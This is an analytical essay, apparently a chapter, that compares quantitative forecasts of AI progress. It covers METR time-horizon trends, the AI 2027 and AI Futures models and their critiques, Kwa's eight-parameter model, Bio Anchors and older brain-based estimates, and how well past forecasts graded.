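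If horizons double every four months, cutting them all by 40% delays any milestone by only three months. But several of the adjustments lower the horizons of the newest systems more than those of older ones, which also slows the measured growth. Suppose horizons appeared to double six times in two years, and a milestone is ten doublings away. At that pace, it is 40 months off. If the latest horizon is actually 40% lower than measured and the earlier ones are correct, the doubling time becomes about 4.6 months and the milestone is about 49 months off.

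### The curve in the AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying timelines model forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. That June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model and its code.

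The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon, starting at 15 minutes. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years, while his colleague Nikola Jurkovic thought about six weeks would be enough. The simulation drew numbers like these at random from ranges. It also drew the type of growth, with a 45% chance of steady exponential growth, a 45% chance of "superexponential" growth (in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before), and a 10% chance of growth that slows down.

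Let T₀ be the time the first doubling takes and a the fraction by which each later one is shorter. The first n doublings then take

T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a.

(The slowing example in the previous section is the same formula with a = −0.2 and n = 4, which gives 5.4T₀.) If a is positive, the total never exceeds T₀/a, even for an infinite number of doublings. Solving for the horizon H at time t, with H₀ as its starting value, gives

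H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a)).

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when t reaches T₀/a, which is 45 months at the model's central values of T₀ = 4.5 months and a = 0.1. The table leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Months from the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
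| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year, the two versions differ by about 20%, well within METR's margins of error. After three years, one gives a week and a half of full-time work and the other gives about five years.

titotal noticed that H₀ does not appear in T₀/a. Someone could start the curve at a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes, and it would still become infinite after 45 months. The date of infinity depends only on the two other numbers, and the original simulation treated one of them, the 10%, as known exactly. With 5% it would be 90 months, and with 15% it would be 30. A May 2025 revision of the model did add uncertainty about this number.

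The superexponential curve also makes disagreement about the milestone harder to see. Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds differ by a factor of about 80 if a year has 2,000 working hours. Under steady growth, horizons reach the lower threshold after about 45 months and the higher one after about 73. Under the superexponential curve, they reach them after about 29 and 37 months. A forecaster who ran only the superexponential version might conclude that the threshold hardly matters, when the gap is small only because that curve is about to become infinite.

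### Other curves through the same points

To test whether the past data required the 10% figure, titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to METR's 11 data points. One was the superexponential formula above, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later doubling about 8.4% shorter than the last. In the other, the exponent was a quadratic in time, so growth sped up but never became infinite. The two curves fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

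titotal then drew six curves with a plausible story for each. One follows METR's plain exponential trend and reaches the two forecasters' thresholds in 2031 and 2035. Another treats the faster growth of 2024–2025 as permanent and reaches them in 2027 and 2029. A third levels off at a horizon of ten hours and never reaches either. titotal endorsed none of them.

More data have not settled which growth shape is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that levels off. All four predict the success or failure of individual attempts about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The version that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 should count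 against some of the shapes, but adding the older systems to the analysis brought the four scores closer together.

The same analysis shows that even "80% success" is ambiguous. Tasks that take people equally long typically differ in difficulty for an AI by a factor of about 4.7 in equivalent time. The 80% horizon for tasks of average difficulty is therefore roughly ten times the horizon for tasks picked at random. (A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and found a smaller discrepancy with METR's published figures, in the opposite direction.) Under accelerating growth, this tenfold difference moves the date of a 125-year horizon only from June 2030 to April 2031. The assumed shape of growth can matter much more, because growth that levels off would almost never reach that horizon.

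titotal's broader complaint was that the AI 2027 model had far too many parameters for 11 points, at least nine for the simpler method and about five more for the other. This is a slightly different problem from the overfitting described earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic set most of their parameters by judgement and did not estimate them from the 11 points, so noise in those points could not distort them much. Errors in judgement could, and the points were too few to reveal them.

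### Where the code and the write-up differed

One assumption in the model was that AI was already speeding up AI research slightly and that the speedup would grow. Lifland's central estimates were a speedup of 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times by the arrival of the superhuman coder. The code interpolated geometrically between them, so the speedup at the halfway point was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1 times.

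titotal ran this backwards. A factor of 1 means that AI gives no help, but the code implied a factor of about 0.6 in 2022, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate in the write-up was that AI had made progress on algorithms 3–30% faster in 2022–2024.

In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that this was a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *gain* from AI, from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add 1. Halfway, that gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or about 1.9. The write-up hardly discussed how the model filled in values between the start and end points, but correcting this moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months.

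The problem with the second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, was that its code did not use the curve shown in its write-up. The method was supposed to begin by estimating when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, with an assumed ceiling about a third above the best human score. titotal found that when the ceiling was fitted as well, the curve implied that scores had almost stopped rising. Changing the ceiling made no difference to the simulation, though, because it used date ranges that the forecasters had entered themselves. Jurkovic's central date was earlier than the whole 80% range from the curve.

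Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they had deliberately used judgement to adjust the curve's result, and that the write-up included the adjusted ranges. titotal had at first missed the table that listed them, and apologised. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the text was unclear and reworded it. Forecasters often have good reasons to adjust a fitted curve, but a reader of the original text could easily have thought that the RE-Bench data determined the date.

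The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing all the problems they had raised, and a few smaller ones, moved the median of the time-horizon method with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo called this a substantial change but said that 30% is still a lot. They regard errors of this size as normal in a young field, and said that correcting one set of wrong inputs moved the forecast of a much-cited earlier model of AI progress from about 2040 to about 2030.

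### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Lifland and Kokotajlo kept the superexponential curve. They admitted that their original reasons for it were underdeveloped and withdrew one of them, but they now thought they should have given it a probability above 45%.

Their main argument for faster-than-exponential growth depends on how a time horizon is defined. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. If an AI is better than people at tasks of every length, its success rate doesn't fall below 80% at any length, so its time horizon is infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's researchers made the same argument in their original paper. If length instead meant the number of steps in a task, there would always be harder tasks and the argument would fail.

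Lifland and Kokotajlo's other argument is that later doublings should be easier because the skills they require carry over from one long task to another. An AI mostly needs more specialised knowledge to go from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks, but to go from thousand-year tasks to two-thousand-year tasks, it needs to be better at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes.

They also answered the nanosecond objection. In their view, how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve to the right. This rule works well with the central values. A system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be about 36 doublings behind one with a horizon of 15 minutes. Its next doubling would take about 16 years, and its horizon would take more than 160 years to become infinite.

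This answers the thought experiment, but the sensitivity it exposed remains. The argument from infinity implies that the curve eventually bends upward, but it doesn't show when the bend starts or how sharp it is, and the forecast date depends on both. The AI Futures Project accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though Lifland and Kokotajlo think this unlikely. Lifland's intuition is that substantial acceleration begins at horizons of weeks to months. A curve that accelerates by 10% per doubling from a 15-minute horizon onward starts accelerating much earlier.

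They gave shorter answers to some other points. They thought that uncertainty about the starting horizon would make little difference. They agreed that simpler models are better, other things being equal, but said they would have to adjust for the missing factors by intuition anyway, and that writing them into the model is more transparent. They agreed with titotal that many curves fit the past data, and accepted "to some extent" that the model understated its uncertainty. (Whether anyone should act on such a model was a larger disagreement, and a separate one.)

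They also acknowledged that the superexponential curve's good match with past horizons was luck, because they had not checked it before publishing. With the bug fixed, that curve matches past horizons much better than it did in titotal's test, and the exponential curve matches the earliest ones worse.

### The AI Futures Model

On 30 December 2025 the group released a replacement, the AI Futures Model. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a company uses ten times as much training compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises thirtyfold.

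The model has three stages. The first ends with the automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI developer. The model relates METR's time horizons to effective compute, so the horizon the forecaster chooses for an automated coder determines how much effective compute the milestone requires. The model then simulates how fast a company reaches that level. As AI improves, it takes over more of the coding, which lets researchers run more experiments, but the experiments also need computing power. Better experiments make the algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute further.

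Progress also gets harder. If S is the efficiency of the algorithms and R is the research effort, S grows at a proportional rate of

R / S^β.

The median estimate of β is about 0.315, so once algorithms are ten times as efficient, a company needs about twice the research effort to keep improving them at the same rate.

The second stage is about research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. It ends when an AI matches the best human researcher. In the third stage AI improves itself without human researchers, and the question is whether this process accelerates. Suppose that computing power is fixed and only taste improves. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Research effort then rises in proportion to S^m, and each doubling of research speed takes

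2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. The median value of m is about 0.248, which gives 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer and progress from this source slows down. If m were 0.35, each doubling would take about 7% less time and progress would accelerate without limit, at least until it met some physical constraint. In 38% of the simulations it accelerates. The AI 2027 model had assumed acceleration, with each doubling taking about 30% less time.

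Some inputs are data, such as METR's time horizons and past growth in computing power and staff. The simulation starts in 2012, so anyone can compare its early years with what happened. The group says other inputs are intuitive guesses. Nobody has measured the time horizon an automated coder needs, and some of the values forecasters use are far outside the range of METR's tasks. One is 125 years, or about 250,000 working hours, which is more than 8,000 times as long as METR's longest task. The evidence on how much research taste varies among people includes a survey with 12 responses.

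### A five-year revision

With median parameters and superexponential growth, the AI 2027 time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model predicts one in December 2031. The group traced this five-year difference to four changes. If the old method assumes exponential growth instead, the difference is about three years.

| Change | Effect on the date | Where it came from |
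|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons | about 1 year later | 0.6 years from 80% horizons growing more slowly than predicted |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years later | Diminishing returns to research, a corrected bug and a new way to fill in the values between |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later | Revised projections |
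| Experiments limited by computing power | about 1 year later | A factor that the old model left out |

Only about 0.6 of the five years is clearly due to AI systems doing worse than the old model predicted. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

The largest change was to include diminishing returns to software research. The old model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of that research, efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. The group says it hadn't noticed this assumption. In the new model, R / S^β falls as the algorithms improve, so the same help from AI has less and less effect.

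The old model's Monte Carlo simulation could not reveal this structural error, because every run treated research effort in the same way. The new model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date, compared with 50% in the old model.

The revision is also some evidence that criticism works, even for a forecast with few residuals to examine. Johnson and titotal ran the old code backwards and compared it with its description, and found some errors within months. These checks don't guarantee that the next error will be found, and the new model has more equations that could contain one.

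### The parameter that moves the date most

In the new model, the parameter d sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. It corresponds to 1 − a in the earlier formula, but applies to the effective compute a doubling needs rather than directly to time. A value of 1 means exponential growth, and the group's median estimate is 0.92.

A simplified calculation shows its influence. It assumes that the 80% horizon is 30 minutes at the end of 2025, that the next doubling takes 5.5 months, and that an automated coder needs 19 doublings, which would bring the horizon to about 130 working years. It ignores help from AI and any slowdown in computing power.

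| d | Time for 19 doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.9 years | late 2028 |
| 0.92 | 4.6 years | mid-2030 |
| 1.00 | 8.7 years | autumn 2034 |
| 1.05 | 14.0 years | end of 2039 |

The full model responds similarly. With Kokotajlo's parameters, it gives 2029 for the automated coder. Changing only d, from his value to 1, gives 2034. Also cutting the doubling time to about four months, the pace since 2024, gives 2030. On the model's public website, setting d to 0.99 and leaving the other inputs at their defaults gave January 2040.

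The past data rule out some values of d but leave a wide range. Lifland therefore estimated how hard different doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93. Comparing the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years gave about 0.7. He chose 0.92, partly because 0.7 fits the past data poorly. He does not consider his intuitions strong evidence, but thinks they deserve considerable weight because there is so little other evidence.

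Even the present doubling time, which seems closer to a measurement, depends on the start date a forecaster chooses. METR's 80% horizon was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26 minutes for GPT-5. The AI Futures Project calculates that this implies a doubling time of about seven months, counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Counting from April, when the AI 2027 model was published with 15 minutes as its starting value, gives about four months. Seven months matches the pace since 2019 and four months matches the faster recent pace, so a forecaster could use the same two results to support either.

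### Revisions in 2026

A few months later, however, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The first reason it lists is a switch to version 1.1 of METR's time horizons, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes as the original method with a larger set of tasks.

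This was a change in data, unlike most of the five-year revision. But a new set of tasks changes the results even of systems that METR had already tested, so part of such a shift can come from the new tasks rather than from new ability. In December Kokotajlo had written that he would shorten his timelines if benchmark trends kept up their pace, and that he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

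The next revision, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence, because the modelling and the evidence had improved. It adds material on AI companies' revenue and uplift, which is how much faster people work with AI than without it. The original version relied on METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder.

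Other kinds of data can help the model rely less heavily on one trend, which refining the time-horizon curve can't do. Kokotajlo had said in December that this reliance made him nervous, and that he would rather extrapolate uplift if good measurements existed. Uplift is closer to what the model needs, because it concerns the speed of real work and doesn't require anyone to guess what a 125-year task would involve.

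Revenue forecasts don't depend on METR's tasks or curves. In December 2025 the group put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing roughly fourfold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The agreement with the time-horizon forecasts provides less support than it appears to, because both assume that a few years of very fast growth will continue. The group notes that every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off.

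## Have simple models of AI progress done as well as complex ones?

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, noted that changing just one of them, how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes, could put the automated coder as early as 2028 or as late as 2049. He doubted that anyone could estimate this parameter precisely, because time horizons are so loosely defined. In February 2026 he proposed a model with eight parameters and no time horizons in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The model forecasts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.

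### Kwa's two equations

The first equation describes how fast AI software improves. Let S be the efficiency of the software, C the computing power available, L the amount of human labour and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. Then

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI does 90% of the tasks, people have ten times as much time for each one that remains. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power help, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by S shows that the growth rate of S equals research effort divided by S^β, the same form as in the AI Futures Model.

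The second equation turns software and computing power into automation:

f = 1 / (1 + (E/CS)^v).

CS is the effective compute of the best AI, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The larger v is, the faster automation increases as effective compute grows. The share of tasks automated follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Kwa made three assumptions that push the forecast later. He left out faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons. He assumed that AI never automates all the work, whereas the AI Futures Model's curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI eventually does all the coding. He also assumed that plentiful AI work on one task can't make up for a shortage of work on another. A fourth simplification, that computing power can substitute for labour without limit, makes the forecast earlier, but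 Kwa thinks this changes little.

In January 2026, on Kwa's estimates, software efficiency was rising fivefold a year and AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks. He had computing power growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. He called his parameter values educated guesses, based on other timeline models and on asking around. With these inputs the median date for 99% automation is in 2032. (The write-up gives both the middle and the end of the year.)

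Kwa spent about 15 hours on the work and doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. He wanted to backtest the model on earlier years, but it mainly describes AI's growing share of the research, and AI did very little of the research before 2025.

### A version by hand

The second equation is simple enough to use without a computer. It can be rearranged as f/(1 − f) = (CS/E)^v. The left side is 1 when AI can do half of the tasks and 99 when it can do 99% of them, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v), or e^(4.6/v), between those two points. If software improves fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

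| 1/v | Growth in effective compute, from 50% to 99% | Time at 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 1,000-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2.5 | about 100,000-fold | 4.5 years |
| 4.2 | about 240 million-fold | 7.5 years |

The first and last rows are the ends of Kwa's range for 1/v. If 1/v is 2.85, the middle of that range, and AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, the calculation gives 5.7 years, or September 2031. The simulation's median is only about a year later.

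The hand version leaves out the way automation speeds up research, which would make the date earlier, and the later slowdown in the growth of computing power, which would make it later. It also assumes that software keeps improving fivefold a year. With β = 0.65, research output would have to rise about 2.8-fold every year to sustain that. With α = 0.2 and ζ = 0.7, which are within Kwa's ranges, the early growth in computing power and staff would raise it only about 2.2-fold a year.

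Most of the growth in Kwa's model comes from computing power, and automation adds less. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, people have a hundred times as much time for each of the others, but with α = 0.2 this raises research output only about 2.5-fold. That gain happens once and is spread over several years.

Kwa's sensitivity analysis shows, as the hand calculation did, that the date depends mainly on β and 1/v. Setting β to 0.9 gives 2034, and the median reaches 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. His colleague David Rein would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2, which moves the date in the hand calculation by about seven months.

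From this and other variations, Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. That exception is a large one, because the logistic curve makes going from 99% to 99.9% about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. If the last few tasks are much harder for AI than the earlier ones, the curve has the wrong shape, and varying β and v won't reveal the error.

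### What the agreement is worth

The AI Futures Model, with Lifland's median parameters, predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, less than a year before Kwa's median. The two milestones differ, but Kwa took the similar results as a sign that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification.

The agreement between the two models shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require time horizons to grow faster than exponentially or AI to take over every task, which are two of the assumptions critics doubt most. But it isn't evidence about the assumptions the models share. Kwa based his model on the larger one, and he used the same law for software and similar projections of computing power after 2030. If investment in data centres collapses in 2028, both models' dates will be too early for the same reason.

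The simpler model can also understate uncertainty. Kwa removed a parameter that could move the date by 21 years, so the output no longer reflects uncertainty about it. He replaced the parameter with guesses about how much of the research AI can already do and how fast that share is rising.

The forecast depends heavily on those guesses. Suppose AI could do 20% of the tasks at the start of 2025, and a year later it made researchers 1.6 times as productive. In Kwa's model this uplift is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI can do, so f was 37.5%. If the curve keeps its slope, AI reaches 99% of tasks in late 2031. If the uplift was 1.8 instead, f was 44% and the date is early 2030. Few surveys could detect the difference between these uplifts, but it moves the forecast by more than a year and a half.

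People can now measure uplift, but not the time horizon an automated coder will need. In METR's *Notes* in July 2026, Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before they had AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone plausibly made the company's individual researchers more than twice as productive. The top of his range for January had been twice. This fits a rising share, but it comes from one company and depends on how extra code translates into extra research.

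### Dates from the size of the brain

Simple models of AI progress are much older than Kwa's. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a human brain does about 10 trillion operations per second. He extended the trend in computing power to predict that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and he expected human-level AI around then. Supercomputers were that fast by 2010, but nobody had built human-level AI. Moravec had already moved his date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made similar calculations and each predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s.

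The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used Moravec's case to attack the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that when AGI arrives depends on three things, and that ignorance of any one of them is enough to ruin a forecast. The first is the available computing power, which forecasters can read off a graph. The second is how fast knowledge of algorithms improves, which is much harder to quantify. The third is how much computing power an AI needs at each level of that knowledge, about which he thought people know almost nothing.

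He illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, someone who didn't know the current minimum would know that the danger was growing but couldn't predict when the world would end.

### One wrong growth rate

Yudkowsky was really criticizing a far more elaborate version of Moravec's calculation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report known as Bio Anchors. It forecast when we would get transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report is 169 pages long, and its main results are a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

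Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020. Since nobody knew, she took a weighted average of several guesses. Some started from the human brain, and one from all the computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history (about 10^45 operations). She then estimated how fast effective compute would grow, and used that to work out when a company could afford the training.

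The evolutionary guess, which critics mocked, had little effect on the forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the high and low guesses roughly cancel out, and dropping all but the most plausible one barely changes the result. The assumed growth rate mattered much more. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. In 2025, John Crox compared the assumptions with data from the research group Epoch AI and found that it had grown about 10.7-fold a year.

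Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, which measured how much computing power image-recognition systems needed to match a system from 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She suspected that progress on transformative AI would be slower than on such a narrow task, so she used about 1.3-fold a year. Epoch's figure for frontier AI was 3-fold a year. Later research found that the measured pace can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and image recognition was by then an easy task.

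The training requirement in her model was roughly a trillion times the computing power behind GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow a trillion-fold at a constant rate. (Cotra's median was later than the first row implies because she expected growth to slow.)

| Assumed annual growth | Time to grow a trillion-fold | Delay if the requirement is ten times higher |
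|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (Cotra's estimate) | 22 years | 1.8 years |
| 8.3-fold (only algorithmic progress corrected) | 13 years | 1.1 years |
| 10.7-fold (Epoch's figures) | 12 years | 1.0 year |

A tenfold error in the requirement throws the forecast off by a year or two, while the error in algorithmic progress alone throws it off by about nine years. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

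The second of Yudkowsky's three unknowns caused most of the error, so he had named the right kind of problem. Nostalgebraist had also complained at the time that an elaborate model can depend on one or two parameters its maker has barely studied. He thought Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing power, was the crucial one, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had entered algorithmic efficiency and other core inputs as single values instead of distributions, which made the forecast overconfident. Fixing the number of doublings in the earlier example was the same oversight.

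In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a more complex version in which AI speeds up AI research. The added complexity moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030. Updating a few inputs therefore made a larger difference than adding the feedback. Lifland and Kokotajlo cited this revision in their own defence.

Astral Codex Ten counts the corrected date in the method's favor, because one or two better inputs in 2020 would have produced a forecast that now looks prescient. But it looks prescient only compared with what forecasters now expect. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the corrected date is still untested, and Crox had five more years of data when he corrected the inputs. We still don't know how much computing power is enough, which was the third of Yudkowsky's unknowns.

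The same caution applies to Kurzweil and Legg. Their simple estimates from about 2000 are closer to many present forecasts than the one in Cotra's report, which is impressive if the present forecasts turn out to be right. But Moravec used the same method, and the first date he predicted was much too early.

### A bound instead of a date

Some people used Cotra's report without treating it as a prediction of the year transformative AI would arrive. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful for judging which forecasts would be hard to defend. He expected developers to build transformative AI in some other way than the brute-force training the model assumes, and he thought that factors missing from it, such as the difficulty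 of getting suitable training data, would almost certainly matter.

On Cotra's numbers, companies could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing by 2060. Researchers would also have had 40 years to solve other problems. Based on these two points, Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, though he could sympathise with estimates from 25% to 75%. He put the chance by 2100 at two in three. For 2036, he gave at least 10% and had little sympathy for estimates above 50%.

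The error in Cotra's growth rate affects these bounds differently. Faster growth makes computing power plentiful sooner, which strengthens the case that transformative AI by 2060 is a serious possibility. It weakens the claim about 2036, which depended partly on computing power still being scarce then, though Karnofsky also thought that 15 years might be too short to assemble the right training data. If the corrected date of 2030 is about right, the people Karnofsky found hard to sympathise with had the better view. A model can give a reliable bound on one side and a poor one on the other, so its users need to know which way its errors are likely to go.

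### The straight line since 2025

METR's trend is simpler than any of these models. Its time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, so they lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster can make a prediction by extending that line.

The table extrapolates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. The third column uses the shorter doubling time of about four months that some forecasters already saw in the most recent results.

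| System | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | about 12 hours |

The long-run trend line was too low by a factor of two after nine months and nearly four after a year. The faster line did much better, but a forecaster in early 2025 would have had to choose it based on a few data points. Extending a trend line therefore still required judgement about which part of the past to use.

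In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 60% interval of about 15 to 40 hours. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 within weeks. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

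The measurement alone doesn't establish that conclusion, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean Opus 4.6 had barely improved on Opus 4.5, and the high end would mean it had already passed Cotra's entire January interval. Cotra relied partly on other evidence. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 METR software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), which would take a person weeks or months.

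Cotra also suspected that the straight line might stop tracking ability. People can split most year-long projects into parts that take days or weeks. If AI agents can do the same, a system that is reliable at 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length. Its measured time horizon would then shoot up without a comparable jump in ability. This is a problem for any model, simple or complex, that starts from time horizons.

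### Forecasts that people have graded

*AI 2027* included enough numbers for its makers to grade its first year. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The table also includes two results from a separate survey of forecasters' predictions for the end of 2025.

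| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Same benchmark, end of 2025 (survey) | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Combined revenue of leading AI companies (survey) | about half the outcome | about twice the forecast |
| Leading company worth $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 |

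Forecasters overestimated scores on the benchmark and underestimated sales. A high benchmark score also doesn't reliably indicate usefulness. METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the benchmark's tests.

The figure of 65% depends on how the predictions are graded. The project averaged over categories because seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The grade for time horizons also depends on which forecast is graded. METR's 80% horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had published, which contained an error. On this measure the complex model did better than the seven-month straight line, although its makers had admitted that its good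 fit to earlier horizons was luck.

The low grade for uplift, by contrast, is largely due to a change in the estimated starting point. *AI 2027* came out before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project then decided that its estimate of uplift in early 2025 had been too high. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

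In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence. If everything continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which shifts the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Adjusting the dates like this is a sensible way to use a detailed scenario, but it assumes that the order of events is right and only the speed is wrong.

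Forecasters without any such model have made large errors too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with questions about AI. Its superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, including this one, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

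Others were far too optimistic about 2025. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, which *2025 in AI predictions* graded as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, before the year ended, but none did. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to 100,000 that his company would have an AI as good as he was at proving theorems with a computer, but it didn't. These three aren't a fair sample of optimists, because people remember bold claims more than cautious ones.

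These grades cover benchmarks, revenue and competitions, but the models were built to predict when much larger events will happen. Among those predictions, only Moravec's date of 2010 has clearly passed. Automated coders, 99% automation of AI research and transformative AI are all unresolved, so nobody can yet rank Kwa's eight-parameter model against the AI Futures Model, which has 33. One of the next forecasts to come due is Cotra's 10% chance that AI will do all AI research, with no humans necessary, by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, it will provide little evidence about whether 10% was a better or worse forecast than 1%.

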